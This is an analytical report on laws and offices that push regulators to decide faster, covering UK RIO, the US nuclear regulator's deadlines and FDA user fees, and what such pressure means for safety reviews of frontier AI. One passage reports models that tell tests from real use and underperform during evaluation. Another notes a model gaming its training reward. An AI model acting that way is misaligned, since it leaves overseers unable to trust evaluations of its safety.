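# Speed mandates for regulators and the careful review of frontier AI

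## What a speed mandate is, and what time buys in a safety review

A speed mandate is a law, order, target, funding condition or dedicated office that requires or pushes a regulator to decide sooner. They matter most where a firm needs a regulator's approval before it can sell a product. In the United States, for example, a new medicine needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and a new type of airliner needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration. During the review, the firm earns nothing from the product and the public goes without it. In 2025 and 2026, governments extended some of these measures to artificial intelligence (AI), where most safety review before release is still voluntary.

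Regulators usually have some freedom to choose when they decide, and politicians use numerous instruments to limit that freedom, as Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, observe. Six of them recur:

- Promoting offices and duties, which give someone inside government the job of getting products or projects through review.
- User fees, which applicants pay to fund the regulator. US drug firms have paid them since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA), in exchange for goals on review time.
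- Decision deadlines, which fix a date by which the regulator must act. If the date passes, the rules may provide for approval, refusal or an extension.
- Expedited pathways, which shorten the review, accept less evidence before approval, or both.
- Delegation, which lets employees of the regulated firm make safety findings on the regulator's behalf.
- Regulatory sandboxes, in which selected firms test products under supervision for a limited time, sometimes with waivers from existing rules.

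### The two errors

A regulator can make two kinds of error: a missed hazard, when it clears a product with a serious fault that its review did not find, and needless delay, when it holds back a product that is safe and useful.

Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, study two errors: approving an ineffective drug (Type I) and rejecting an effective one (Type II). For a clinical trial of a given size, any rule that makes one error rarer makes the other more common. Rejecting every drug, for example, would prevent all Type I errors but would also reject every effective drug. There is a similar tradeoff between approving dangerous drugs and delaying useful ones, though the match is not exact, since a drug can work and still be dangerous, and a rejection is a delay with no end date.

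The right balance depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Conventional trial design caps the chance of approving an ineffective drug at 2.5% and aims for about an 80% chance of approving an effective one, figures borrowed from other industries, particularly manufacturing. Montazerhodjat and Lo instead estimated the harm from each error, using 2010 US data on the burden of different diseases, and calculated the cap that minimises expected harm to patients. The best cap was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which kills nearly everyone who has it at an advanced stage. It was 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver, 8.1% for hypertensive heart disease and 1.2% for prostate cancer. On these figures, the usual 2.5% is far too cautious for a dying patient with no other treatment and somewhat too lax for a man with prostate cancer. The exact percentages depend on the estimates of harm, but a single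 standard of caution seems unlikely to suit all four diseases.

Regulators feel the harm of approving a bad drug more than the harm of delaying a good one. Patients harmed by a bad drug can be identified, and some may sue. People who died while a good drug was under review usually can't be identified, because their death certificates record the disease and nobody can tell which of them the drug would have saved. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary from a free-market think tank, places these people in an "invisible graveyard". Pandolfi, in *The Invisible Graveyard*, quotes Alexander Schmidt, who led the FDA in the 1970s, as saying that he could not find one congressional investigation into a failure to approve a drug, while hearings that criticised approvals were too frequent to count. Pandolfi also suggests that about 30,000 Americans may have died because the US approved beta blockers,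 a class of heart drug, three years later than Britain. Such an estimate has to compare what happened with what would have happened under earlier approval, which is a large part of why these deaths carry so little political weight.

An official who expects to be blamed for approving a harmful product, but not for delaying a good one, has a reason to wait. *Drug Kingpin*, a hostile review in Issues in Science and Technology of Daniel Carpenter's book on the FDA, calls the result defensive decision-making, in which a regulator who feels vaguely uneasy about a new product delays or blocks it. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* gives a hypothetical example in which faster approval leads to hundreds of extra deaths from bad drugs but saves thousands of people who would otherwise have died waiting. A critic who counted only the bad approvals would call the change a disaster. The objection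 to counting this way is sound, and it applies to any study of a speed mandate that measures only safety problems.

The imbalance has limits. An applicant firm knows exactly how many days its product has waited, and it can complain. Missed hazards can be hard to see when the harm is spread thinly or arrives late. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that over 100 experts helped prepare, notes that harms from AI are often difficult to trace to their source, so both errors may leave few identifiable victims in AI.

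### Frontier models and what a review of one consists of

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing computer code or operating software, whereas older systems did one job. Its abilities come from training on very large amounts of data, not from developers programming them line by line. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, though *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) points out that there is no single agreed definition. The wording from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul covers models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any model no more than a year behind the state of the art. Under either definition, the boundary moves as newer models appear, so a model that was on the frontier at its release later drops off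 it without changing.

A review of a frontier model combines several kinds of test. Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with a score. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to make the model do something harmful, adapting as they go. An audit checks the developer's own claims and procedures against a standard, using non-public information. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside testers have worked through an external interface, sending inputs to the model and reading its outputs. Such access reveals little about how the developer monitors and contains the models that its own staff use.

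Brundage and colleagues report that government testers at the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation identified safety issues that developers then fixed before release. But the testers often lack the power to block a release. For example, the 30-day review window that a US order created in June 2026 is voluntary and gives the government no authority to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

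### A simple model of review time

To work out how long a review should last, suppose that a product has a serious fault with probability p, and that t days of testing miss an existing fault with probability e^(−kt). A higher k means more productive testing, and testers need 1/k days on average to find the fault.

The exponential shape follows from a simple model of testing. If testers run m independent trials a day and the fault appears in a small fraction q of them, the chance that it stays hidden for t days is (1 − q)^(mt), or approximately e^(−qmt). So k is q times m. A team that runs 1,000 trials a day needs 30 days on average to find a fault that appears once in 30,000 trials. The team can raise k by running more trials a day or by designing trials that provoke the fault more often.

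Now let c be the cost of one day's delay and H the harm that a missed fault does. The total expected cost of a review of t days is

ct + p·e^(−kt)·H

The first term grows by c each day. The second shrinks each day by pkH·e^(−kt), an amount that gets smaller as testing goes on, because the longer a fault has stayed hidden the less likely it is that there is one left to find. Testing is worth its cost until the two amounts are equal, and solving for t gives the best length:

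t* = (1/k)·ln(pkH/c)

If pkH is less than c, even the first day of testing costs more than it saves, and the best length is zero.

Software engineers have worked with this trade-off for decades. *Optimum Testing Time of Software using Size-Biased Concepts* (2019) credits Dalal and Mallows with weighing the cost of further testing against the expected loss from remaining faults in 1988. In their sequential version, which *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016) restates, the tester decides whether to stop as the results come in, whereas the formula above fixes the length in advance. Goel and Okumoto's release-time model is even closer to that formula, but it has many faults instead of one, each with a detection rate, and repairs cost more after release than before. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009) notes that this model also recommends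 no testing when testing or delay is very expensive.

The following figures are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimates for a real product. Let p be 0.1, so that one product in ten has a serious fault. Let testers need 30 days on average to find it, and let H be 3,000c, so that one missed fault does as much harm as 3,000 days of delay. Then pkH/c is 10, and the best review length is 30 × ln 10, or about 69 days. The chance of clearing a faulty product falls from 10% to 1%. The table varies these assumptions, with losses expressed as equivalent days of delay.

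| Case | Mean days to find a fault | Harm of a missed fault | Length of review | Chance of clearing a faulty product | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case, best length | 30 | 3,000c | 69 days | 1% | 99c |
| Less harmful fault, best length | 30 | 1,000c | 36 days | 3% | 66c |
| Twice the testing effort, best length | 15 | 3,000c | 45 days | 0.5% | 60c |
| Starting case, 30-day limit | 30 | 3,000c | 30 days | 3.7% | 140c |
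| Twice the testing effort, 30-day limit | 15 | 3,000c | 30 days | 1.4% | 71c |

The simplest case for speed is that a less harmful fault justifies a shorter review and a higher remaining risk. If an agency reviews every product as though H were 3,000c, but H is 1,000c for many of them, it holds those products 33 days too long.

A 30-day limit on the starting case saves 39 days, but it nearly quadruples the chance of clearing a faulty product and raises the total cost from 99c to 140c. Doubling the testing effort shortens the best review by 24 days and halves the remaining risk. Even under the 30-day limit, the larger team leaves a risk of 1.4%, close to what the smaller team achieved in 69 days. Adding capacity can therefore reduce both errors, while a shorter deadline alone reduces one and increases the other. Similarly, a larger clinical trial can reduce both of the errors that Montazerhodjat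 and Lo describe.

The table leaves out the wages of the extra testers, so doubling the effort is worthwhile only if it costs less than the 39c it saves. More capacity also does not always shorten the best review. If H were only 500c, doubling the effort would lengthen it from 15 days to 18, because testing that was barely worth doing before would become more worthwhile. The remaining risk would still halve, from 6% to 3%.

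The formula also counts only days of testing, while an application to a real agency may spend many days in a queue. A mandate that removes this idle time does not reduce safety. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a standard result from queueing theory, in which the average wait rises steeply as a team approaches full load. By their formula, a team that is busy 90% of the time cuts the average wait by a factor of 22 if it doubles its capacity. They also show that when the queue is long, each hour spent on one item delays all the others, so a rational reviewer checks fewer items and checks them less thoroughly. This result is derived from a model of office staff who check the output of AI tools, not from observations of regulators. If it holds for safety reviewers too, a deadline without extra staff does more harm than the table shows, since it lowers k as well as t.

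Carpenter, who is known for his research on FDA deadlines, similarly concluded in Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) that Congress should pay for the staff the FDA needs and consider the quality of the approval process as well as its speed.

The six devices change different variables in the model. A deadline caps t. A user fee raises k, provided the agency spends the money on reviewers and better tools. An expedited pathway may raise k by organising the work better, or it may just stop the testing earlier. Delegation adds testers, but they work for the firm that loses money with each day of delay. A sandbox keeps H low as long as few people use the product, and a promoting office mostly makes the regulator give more weight to c. Whether a speed mandate made review worse therefore depends on how k changed as t fell.

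### Where the model fails for frontier AI

Nobody knows p, k or H for a frontier model. The closest thing to a measurement of p covers ordinary misbehaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations between users and an earlier OpenAI model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. For one behaviour, a way of gaming the model's training reward, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. This is useful progress for faults common enough to count, but a fault that could cause a catastrophe may never have occurred in anyone's records.

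The value of p also depends on what firms choose to submit, and firms know more about their products than the regulator does. In Carpenter and Ting's theory of drug approval, the likelihood of each error depends on how much the firm's own experiments cost and how long they last. A change in the rules can affect both what firms submit and how well the regulator checks it.

The value of k depends heavily on how rare the fault is. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines how much a clean test result should shift belief between the hypothesis that a model does harm at a given rate and the hypothesis that it does so at half that rate. If the higher rate is 1%, 520 prompts with no harmful reply reduce the odds of that rate about fourteenfold. If it is 0.1%, the same result only multiplies the odds by 0.77. If it is below roughly 1.4 harmful replies per 100,000,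 even 100,000 clean prompts cannot halve the odds, so more days of the same testing add almost no evidence. Sharper tests can add much more. Kaur calculates that if a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one clean run carries as much evidence as about 4,400 clean ordinary prompts at the 0.1% rate.

Uncertainty about k also limits what a regulator can promise. Suppose testing in the 69-day review turns out to be half as productive as assumed. The regulator can either keep the date and accept a remaining risk of 3.2% instead of 1%, or keep the 1% target and extend the review to 138 days. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a far more detailed simulation of AI development. In its scenario, a regulator cannot guarantee both a ceiling on risk and a deadline if it cannot rule out that safety research is half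 as productive as the fitted value.

Faults also differ in how hard they are to find, which a single k does not capture. Suppose that half of the 10% risk comes from faults that testers find in 5 days on average and half from faults that take 300 days. After 30 days the easy faults are practically gone, but the total risk is still 4.5%, and another 39 days reduce it only to 4.0%. Testing may never find some faults. Bartolucci and Vivo allow for this with a floor, a share of errors that no amount of review removes. If that share is one in five, the best review length in the starting case falls slightly, to 62 days, and the remaining risk triples to 3%.

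There is reason to think that frontier models have such faults. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and experiments have shown models performing below their ability during evaluation. A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test can pass many tests without being safe in real use. Bengio and colleagues also warn that the risk may not be low even if red-teamers find none, and that computer scientists cannot yet give robust numerical assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour.

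An error in H has a limited effect on the length of the review because the formula uses only the logarithm of H. In the starting case, a fault ten times as harmful adds 69 days. But the formula always leads to release eventually, however great the harm. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* mentions an option the formula omits, which is not to use the system at all. It is the best choice when repairing a fault after release costs too much compared with the system's usefulness. The case for that option is strongest where the harm is irreversible. The FDA can have a drug withdrawn and an aviation authority can ground a fleet, which stops further harm but doesn't undo the harm already done. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall them.

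## Offices and duties that press regulators to decide faster

A government can make a regulator take delay more seriously without changing the standard products must meet. It can set up a central office to chase slow decisions, require regulators by law to consider economic growth, and publish how long their decisions take. Ministers can also send regulators written priorities, known in Britain as steers, and appoint leaders who share their aims. The UK now uses all these methods. The United States has put similar pressure on its nuclear regulator, and has also imposed fixed deadlines and a rewrite of some safety rules.

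### The UK's Regulatory Innovation Office

The Regulatory Innovation Office (RIO) opened in October 2024 inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Labour Party had promised it in its manifesto that year, partly to speed up approvals. David Willetts, a former science minister, has chaired it since March 2025. The office began with four priorities: space, engineering biology, AI in healthcare, and drones and other autonomous technology. By mid-2026 it was also working on robotics and defence, according to the UK government's *Regulation Action Plan Progress Report* (2026).

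The office cannot approve a product or overrule a regulator. In a personal essay, *Regulation and innovation*, Willetts (2026) warns that a central body with power to override existing regulators might undermine them and add a stage to every review. His staff instead ask firms what is delaying their products, find the cause, and press the responsible regulator or department to remove it.

For example, one start-up had permission from the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) to fly drones over farmland, but it expected to need a separate assessment from the Health and Safety Executive before the drones could drop slug pellets. Waiting for it would have meant missing the autumn planting season and losing a year's revenue. RIO asked the Executive whether the assessment was necessary, and the Executive confirmed that it was not. If Willetts is right that the pellets were already known to work, the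 delay was needless and ending it did not reduce safety.

Other methods affect the regulator's judgement. According to its *About us* page, the Regulatory Innovation Office asks ministers to give regulators "political cover" to act differently and raise their "risk appetite", the amount of risk they are willing to accept. The office also promises to preserve the independence of regulatory decisions, which is hard to reconcile with changing how regulators weigh risk. Many safety rules leave room for judgement, so a bolder regulator can reach a different decision under the same rule. Willetts gives the example of the Covid vaccines, where some of the speed came from a new legal provision for temporary authorisation, but much of it came from regulators reassessing risk within the existing law.

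RIO's grants are easier to defend. Its first-year report (Regulatory Innovation Office, 2025) lists about £8.9 million for experiments by regulators and local authorities, up to £3.6 million for regulators' own use of AI, and £3 million to help the Food Standards Agency assess new kinds of food. The report gives no total budget, and Willetts calls the sums modest, but the money can pay for expertise and better tools, which can reduce both missed hazards and needless delay. The food agency, which Willetts describes as overwhelmed with work since Brexit, is a good candidate for this help.

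### What the office has achieved

Most of RIO's first-year record is activity, such as dealing with more than 150 businesses and over 40 regulators and awarding grants. It also publicised drones that carry blood samples between London hospitals in two minutes instead of 30 by road, but that is a saving in travel time rather than in the time regulators take to decide.

The report gives one measured change in decision time, a fall of more than 60% in approval times for complex drone flights after the CAA introduced a standard risk assessment. Without the number of days before and after, or the mix of applications, it is hard to tell how much of the fall came from better organisation and how much from easier cases or lighter checks. The CAA made the change itself, so it is unclear how much credit RIO deserves.

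The best-known figure, a halving of approval times for novel foods, is still a forecast. It covers foods grown from animal cells or made by precision fermentation, in which microbes produce a chosen ingredient. Willetts says approval takes about five years and the aim is to cut that to two and a half by 2027. The Food Standards Agency plans to finish its safety assessments of the first two cell-cultivated products by February 2027. Seven precision fermentation firms have moved to the next stage of the process, and the number of applications for cell-cultivated products has nearly doubled. This is evidence that firms find the UK more attractive, but a longer queue may also make the target harder to meet.

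According to the July 2026 progress report, RIO had also spoken to over 100 defence businesses and more than 40 organisations and people in robotics, and had agreed milestones with the CAA. An operator began the first drone deliveries direct to British consumers in Darlington in May. The report's account of RIO gives no new figure for decision time.

RIO has also agreed measures of progress with both regulators. For drones, the CAA will publish the number and complexity of applications, the average approval time, user satisfaction, the number of approvals and the size of the market. It will also show how much of the processing time is due to the regulator and how much to the applicant, which should help identify the cause of delays. For novel foods, the measures are how many firms pass each stage, how long they take, and their feedback. Neither list includes a safety outcome, such as accidents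 per flight or illness from an approved food. Some of the data exist, since one RIO grant pays the CAA to analyse air accident reports with AI, but RIO does not use them to judge whether faster approval has worked.

### The growth duty and ministerial targets

The UK tried a legal duty before it tried a central office. Section 108 of the *Deregulation Act 2015* requires certain regulators to "have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth" and to act only when action is needed and proportionate. The Act's explanatory notes attribute the duty to a review that found regulators tended to treat growth as less important than their other statutory duties. The duty took effect in March 2017, and the government extended it to the communications, energy and water regulators in May 2024, according to the Department for Business and Trade. The UK government's *Growth Duty Statutory Guidance*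 (2024) encourages regulators to become "more speedy and agile in decision making". Wildlife and Countryside Link, a coalition of environmental groups, raised concerns with Parliament about extending the duty to the water regulator.

A regulator can satisfy a duty to "have regard" to growth by considering growth and then deciding as it would have anyway. Willetts thinks the duty has had little effect on many regulators. The National Audit Office's *Regulating for growth* (2026), by the UK's public spending watchdog, found that 71% of the 56 regulators it surveyed had taken specific steps to implement the duty. The energy regulator said the duty contributed to its decision to accelerate £28 billion of investment in electricity transmission. But the auditors could not establish any effect on growth. The business department had no definitive list of the regulators the duty covers, and when it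 asked for voluntary reports in 2024, only 18 replied.

The government responded by supervising regulators more closely. In its Regulation Action Plan of March 2025, it committed to cutting the administrative costs of regulation by 25%, and key regulators made 60 pledges. Departments now publish regulators' performance against targets for authorisation decisions, and ministers review the key regulators twice a year. Regulators currently have a duty to consider growth. The government has announced a bill that would require them to actively support it and would give ministerial steers legal backing.

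The government wants regulators to be less averse to risk, but the National Audit Office found that the Treasury and the business department have not asked other departments to state how much risk they would accept. The auditors give the example of mortgages. If a regulator relaxes the rules on who can afford a loan, more people can buy a home, but the regulator must accept that more of them will lose it. If ministers urge regulators to take more risk without setting a limit, regulators have to guess how far to go and may be blamed for guessing wrong.

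Willetts's remedy is for ministers to publish an explicit statement of risk appetite for each regulator. He points out that the Financial Conduct Authority has pressed a parliamentary committee on how much risk to people's savings it would tolerate. Outsiders could also check decisions against a published limit.

### Timing measures for AI

The AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the technology entrepreneur Matt Clifford wrote for the government in January 2025, applies the same approach to AI. It would have regulators report each year on how they had enabled innovation and growth through AI. According to Pinsent Masons' *UK AI action plan provides for shift in regulatory approach*, Clifford suggested measuring how long regulators take to publish guidance and make licence decisions, and what resources they devote to AI. These measures would reveal slow or understaffed regulators, but not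 whether quick decisions were made carefully.

Clifford also proposed a stronger step if these incentives failed: a central body with "higher risk tolerance" would be able to license trials of AI products, overriding the rules of individual regulators and taking on the liability. This resembles the government's later AI Growth Lab, a planned sandbox covering the whole economy. Malcolm Dowden, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, objected that regulators who put protecting people's rights ahead of promoting innovation could find themselves "sidelined and overridden". The threat of being overridden could influence regulators even if ministers never carried it out.

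The government endorsed all 50 of Clifford's recommendations. A year later it had met 38 of them, but only half of the recommendations on regulation, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Ministers have also written to 19 regulators asking each for a plan to support safe AI innovation and an annual progress report (UK government, *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*).

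### Replacing the head of a regulator

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decides whether mergers may go ahead and enforces competition law. The replacement of its chair shows how ministers can apply pressure through appointments, although the CMA is not a safety regulator. Classic FM's *Chair of UK's competition regulator removed by government* (2025) reports that the prime minister and two senior colleagues wrote to the CMA and other regulators on Christmas Eve 2024, telling them to remove barriers to growth. On 21 January 2025 the government replaced the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business.

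The UK government's *The Competition and Markets Authority* (2025), a statement to Parliament, describes Bokkerink's departure as a resignation. The BBC's *Government ousts UK competition watchdog chair* instead reports that ministers forced him out because he had not convinced them that the CMA was focused enough on growth. Government sources told the BBC that they wanted to send a signal while senior ministers were seeking investment at Davos. The chancellor, Rachel Reeves, said there that Bokkerink had a "different strategic approach" and had recognised the need to make way for someone who shared the government's mission, according to Alliance News' *UK CMA boss stepped down over "different approach", says chancellor* (2025).

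Bokkerink defended his record as promoting growth through fair competition. He also warned that competition authorities should not become vulnerable to "short-term expediency or vested interests", Retail Week reported. The government later gave the CMA a steer that called growth its overriding priority, and the CMA began a programme to improve its pace and predictability, according to the law firm Macfarlanes. Because the new chair and the new steer came together, their effects are hard to separate. Parliament had not changed competition law, but the leaders of other regulators could see what had happened to a colleague whom ministers considered too slow to support growth.

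### Licensing deadlines at the US nuclear regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors in the United States. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 directed it to work efficiently and not to limit the use or benefits of nuclear energy unnecessarily. President Trump's executive order of May 2025, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), went further, telling the NRC to set deadlines of 18 months for deciding whether a new reactor can be built and operated, and one year for deciding whether an existing reactor can keep running. Under the order, the clock stops only if the applicant is at fault.

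In the order, Trump argued that the NRC protected Americans from the most remote risks and ignored the downsides, including pollution from the energy sources used instead. Between 1954 and 1978, the government authorised 133 reactors that firms went on to complete. Only two of the reactors authorised since then have entered commercial operation. Trump also pointed out that the NRC charges applicants by the hour, so a longer review brings in more money.

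The order relies on a fixed cap on the hourly fees that the NRC can recover, rather than on automatic approval when the time runs out. Once a review passes the cap, the agency can no longer charge the applicant for further work, which removes the financial reward for slowness. But unfamiliar designs and poor applications are the most likely to reach the cap, and they often need the most scrutiny. A cap that allowed more hours for novel designs would reduce that problem.

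The order also required the NRC to cut staff overall, though teams that license new reactors could grow. It reduced the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of experts who review reactor safety, to the legal minimum and restricted its licensing reviews to "truly novel or noteworthy" issues. Unlike the British measures, the order also reopened safety standards, requiring the NRC to reconsider the assumption that every dose of radiation adds some risk and the related principle of keeping exposure as low as reasonably achievable. If reactor safety changes, researchers will find it hard to tell whether the deadlines, staffing or new standards were responsible.

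### What the NRC has licensed since

In the year after Executive Order 14300, the NRC permitted TerraPower to build an advanced reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming, and renewed 18 operating licences, according to POWER Magazine's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation*. The renewal for the Robinson plant took less than 12 months, a record for that type of renewal.

The NRC issued two more construction permits in the autumn of 2026. The Tennessee Valley Authority received one for a small modular reactor at Clinch River after a 14-month review, four months ahead of schedule (Newsroom America, *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor*, 2026). In November the NRC approved Long Mott, a four-reactor plant in Texas, on an 18-month schedule. Staff completed the safety evaluation a month early, although the NRC had never approved a reactor with this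 type of core (Newsroom America, *NRC Issues First High-Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactor Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years*, 2026).

These times cover only part of the process. The NRC had already issued an early permit for the Clinch River site in 2019, and both projects must still pass a safety review for a separate operating licence before they can load fuel. The construction permits show that the agency can meet its dates, but neither plant has an operating record that could reveal a hazard the review missed.

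The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, denies that speed has made its work less thorough. "We are not rushing our work," he told reporters in May 2026, arguing that the technical basis for many of the new rules had been in development for more than a decade. The announcements of the Clinch River and Long Mott permits give little evidence of how thorough the reviews were. More useful evidence would include the number of questions the staff asked, the number of design changes that resulted, and the hours the work took.

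Some of the time saved seems to come from better organisation. Under a rule the NRC finalised in October 2026, hearings on disputed licences will start once the agency accepts that there is a point to contest, rather than after staff finish their technical review. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that most cases should take about a year, whereas many used to take several. The standards for a licence stay the same, but opponents may have to argue their case before the staff's findings are complete.

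Regulators also save time by reviewing less. The NRC has accelerated licence renewals partly by replacing full environmental impact statements with shorter assessments. When a reporter raised this, Nieh acknowledged that the shorter route has no public comment period on a draft, and that people would have to use the hearing process instead. The NRC also used a shorter assessment for Long Mott. Another October rule, *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy*, lets reviewers build on earlier approvals of demonstration reactors by the energy and war departments. This avoids duplicate work, but an error in the earlier approval is more likely to go uncorrected if the NRC does not check again.

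The workload is another concern. The NRC normally handles three to six new rules a year and spends five to seven years on each. In May 2026 it was working on 33, many of which it hoped to finish in under two years, and it had moved staff from lower-priority work to help. One proposal runs to 553 pages (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). Trump's order required final rules within 18 months, by late November 2026, but Nieh expected the work to continue well into 2027 (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*). The NRC has therefore let a deadline slip when the work needed longer, at least for its own rules.

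### Why governments press for speed, and what they may miss

The main argument for these measures is that regulators are blamed for accidents but seldom for delay. Willetts adds that officials with a narrow remit can miss a product's benefits even when they want to count them. Falls from height killed 50 British workers in 2023–24, a third of all deaths at work. Drones could do some of the inspections for which people now climb tall structures. But the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) is responsible for the risk that a drone hits an aircraft, while the Health and Safety Executive is responsible for falls. A CAA official who minimises risk in the air may therefore increase the total number of deaths without seeing the evidence.

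Slow procedures can also harm the people they are meant to protect. Willetts argues that strict European rules on clinical trials discouraged flexible designs that would have let researchers stop unsafe treatments sooner, so some patients stayed on them for longer. For difficult cases, he wants a group of ministers to weigh the benefits across departments and send the regulator a letter of instruction. If something then went wrong, officials could show that elected politicians had accepted the risk. This is a serious answer to defensive decision-making, and it puts responsibility on people whom voters can remove. But it also lets ministers who want good news on growth decide how much safety evidence is enough.

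It is hard to tell when the pressure has gone far enough. An office that counts only days and satisfied applicants has no reason to notice when reviews get worse. In the starting case of the review-time model, the best review lasts 69 days and has a total expected cost of 99c. A regulator that counts each day of delay at half its true cost will review for 90 days, which raises the total to 105c. If an office then pushes so hard that the regulator counts delay at twice its true cost, the review shrinks to 48 days, the chance of clearing a faulty product rises from 0.5% to 2%, and the total cost rises to 108c. The office would report that it had saved 42 days, although the public would be slightly worse off than before it intervened.

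Part of the remedy is to publish safety results next to decision times. For drones, the CAA could compare accident rates among operators approved before and after the change in procedure, adjusting for the difficulty of their flights. For reactors, safety results would take much longer to appear, so outside experts would have to re-examine a sample of finished reviews for problems the staff missed.

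## User fees that pay for faster drug reviews

The British offices and the American nuclear order pushed regulators to work faster with little extra money. In 1992, Congress instead passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), which combined time goals for the FDA with funding from drug companies.

### The bargain of 1992

By the late 1980s, a typical new drug took more than 12 years to get from first synthesis to approval, including 2.6 years at the FDA, as Grabowski and Wang note in *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* Many medicines went on sale in Europe before they did in the United States, a gap known as the drug lag. When the Act passed, other countries were the first to approve 70% of new medicines, according to *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), a letter from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that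 wants Congress to renew the fees.

AIDS activists made the harm from delays harder to ignore. Under pressure from them and other groups, the FDA began reviewing AIDS drugs first, and in 1988 it created a faster development process for drugs for life-threatening diseases with no satisfactory treatment. These changes helped patients with a small number of diseases. Reviewing every new drug faster would take more staff than Congress was willing to fund, so the drug firms agreed to pay for the extra staff.

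In return for the fees, the FDA agreed to a goal of acting on 90% of priority applications, which cover drugs likely to be a significant advance, within six months. For standard applications, the goal was 90% within 12 months, later shortened to ten. To "act" means to complete the review and send the firm a letter that either approves the drug or explains what is wrong with the application, so refusing a drug also counts toward the goal.

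### Who pays, and what the money buys

In the first year, a firm paid $100,000 to submit an application that relied on clinical data. In the fiscal year that began in October 2026, it pays $4,600,753, or half that if the application needs no clinical data, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. Firms also pay $416,857 a year for each approved product, up to five products per application. Drugs for rare diseases are usually exempt from the application fee, and a small business can ask the FDA to waive the fee for its first application. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports that the FDA expects to raise about $1.5 billion this year before adjustments.

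The application fee is due on submission, so the FDA receives the same amount whether it approves the drug or refuses it. Resubmitting a refused application is free, so a refusal can create more work for the agency without bringing in another fee. The FDA also earns nothing extra from a longer review, unlike the nuclear regulator, which charges by the hour. The FDA charges the annual fee only on approved products, but approving more of them brings in little extra revenue. The agency sets its rates from the revenue it needs, so an extra product mostly lowers the rate for the others.

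Congress reserved the original fees for reviewing new drugs. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that most of the growth in the FDA's drug centre had gone into shortening reviews. They warned that limited resources could leave the agency slow to detect the risks of new drugs and tell the public about them. Faster approval makes this monitoring more important, because any hazard the review missed reaches patients sooner. The proposed agreement for 2028 to 2032 does cover Sentinel, the FDA's system for tracking the safety of drugs already on sale, according to American Action Forum's *Weekly Checkup*.

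By law, the fees must add to public funding for drug review, not replace it. The FDA therefore loses the right to keep a year's fees if Congress lets the agency's public funding for that year fall below an inflation-adjusted baseline. This discourages large cuts, but it does not stop the public share from shrinking as the fees grow. Fees supplied close to half of the money for drug review in the early 2000s. By 2014 they supplied more than 60%, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills (2014), a consumer publication critical of the system. RAPS reports that user fees of all kinds, including those on medical devices and generic drugs, provided about half of the FDA's entire budget in 2025.

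### How the FDA and industry negotiate the goals

Congress has to renew the fees every five years. The time goals are in a separate commitment letter, which the FDA negotiates with the drug industry and then sends to Congress. Minutes covered in RAPS's *PDUFA VIII* show that, before the latest letter, officials and industry representatives met in subgroups and proposed changes to each other's drafts. The two sides needed 127 sessions, according to *BIO 2026* (Orelli, 2026). The FDA also consults patients and other outsiders, but the bargaining was over by the time it held a public meeting on the draft in September 2026.

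The FDA can't collect the fees after September 2027 without a new law. It must send the letter to Congress by 15 January 2027, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*. In November 2026 a senior FDA official said the midterm elections were unlikely to affect the renewal, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*.

The proposed letter keeps the current goals for reviewing new drugs but would let the FDA extend a goal date once at its own discretion, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). An extension would help reviewers who find a possible hazard late in the process. Without one, they have to miss the goal, refuse the drug or approve it before resolving the question.

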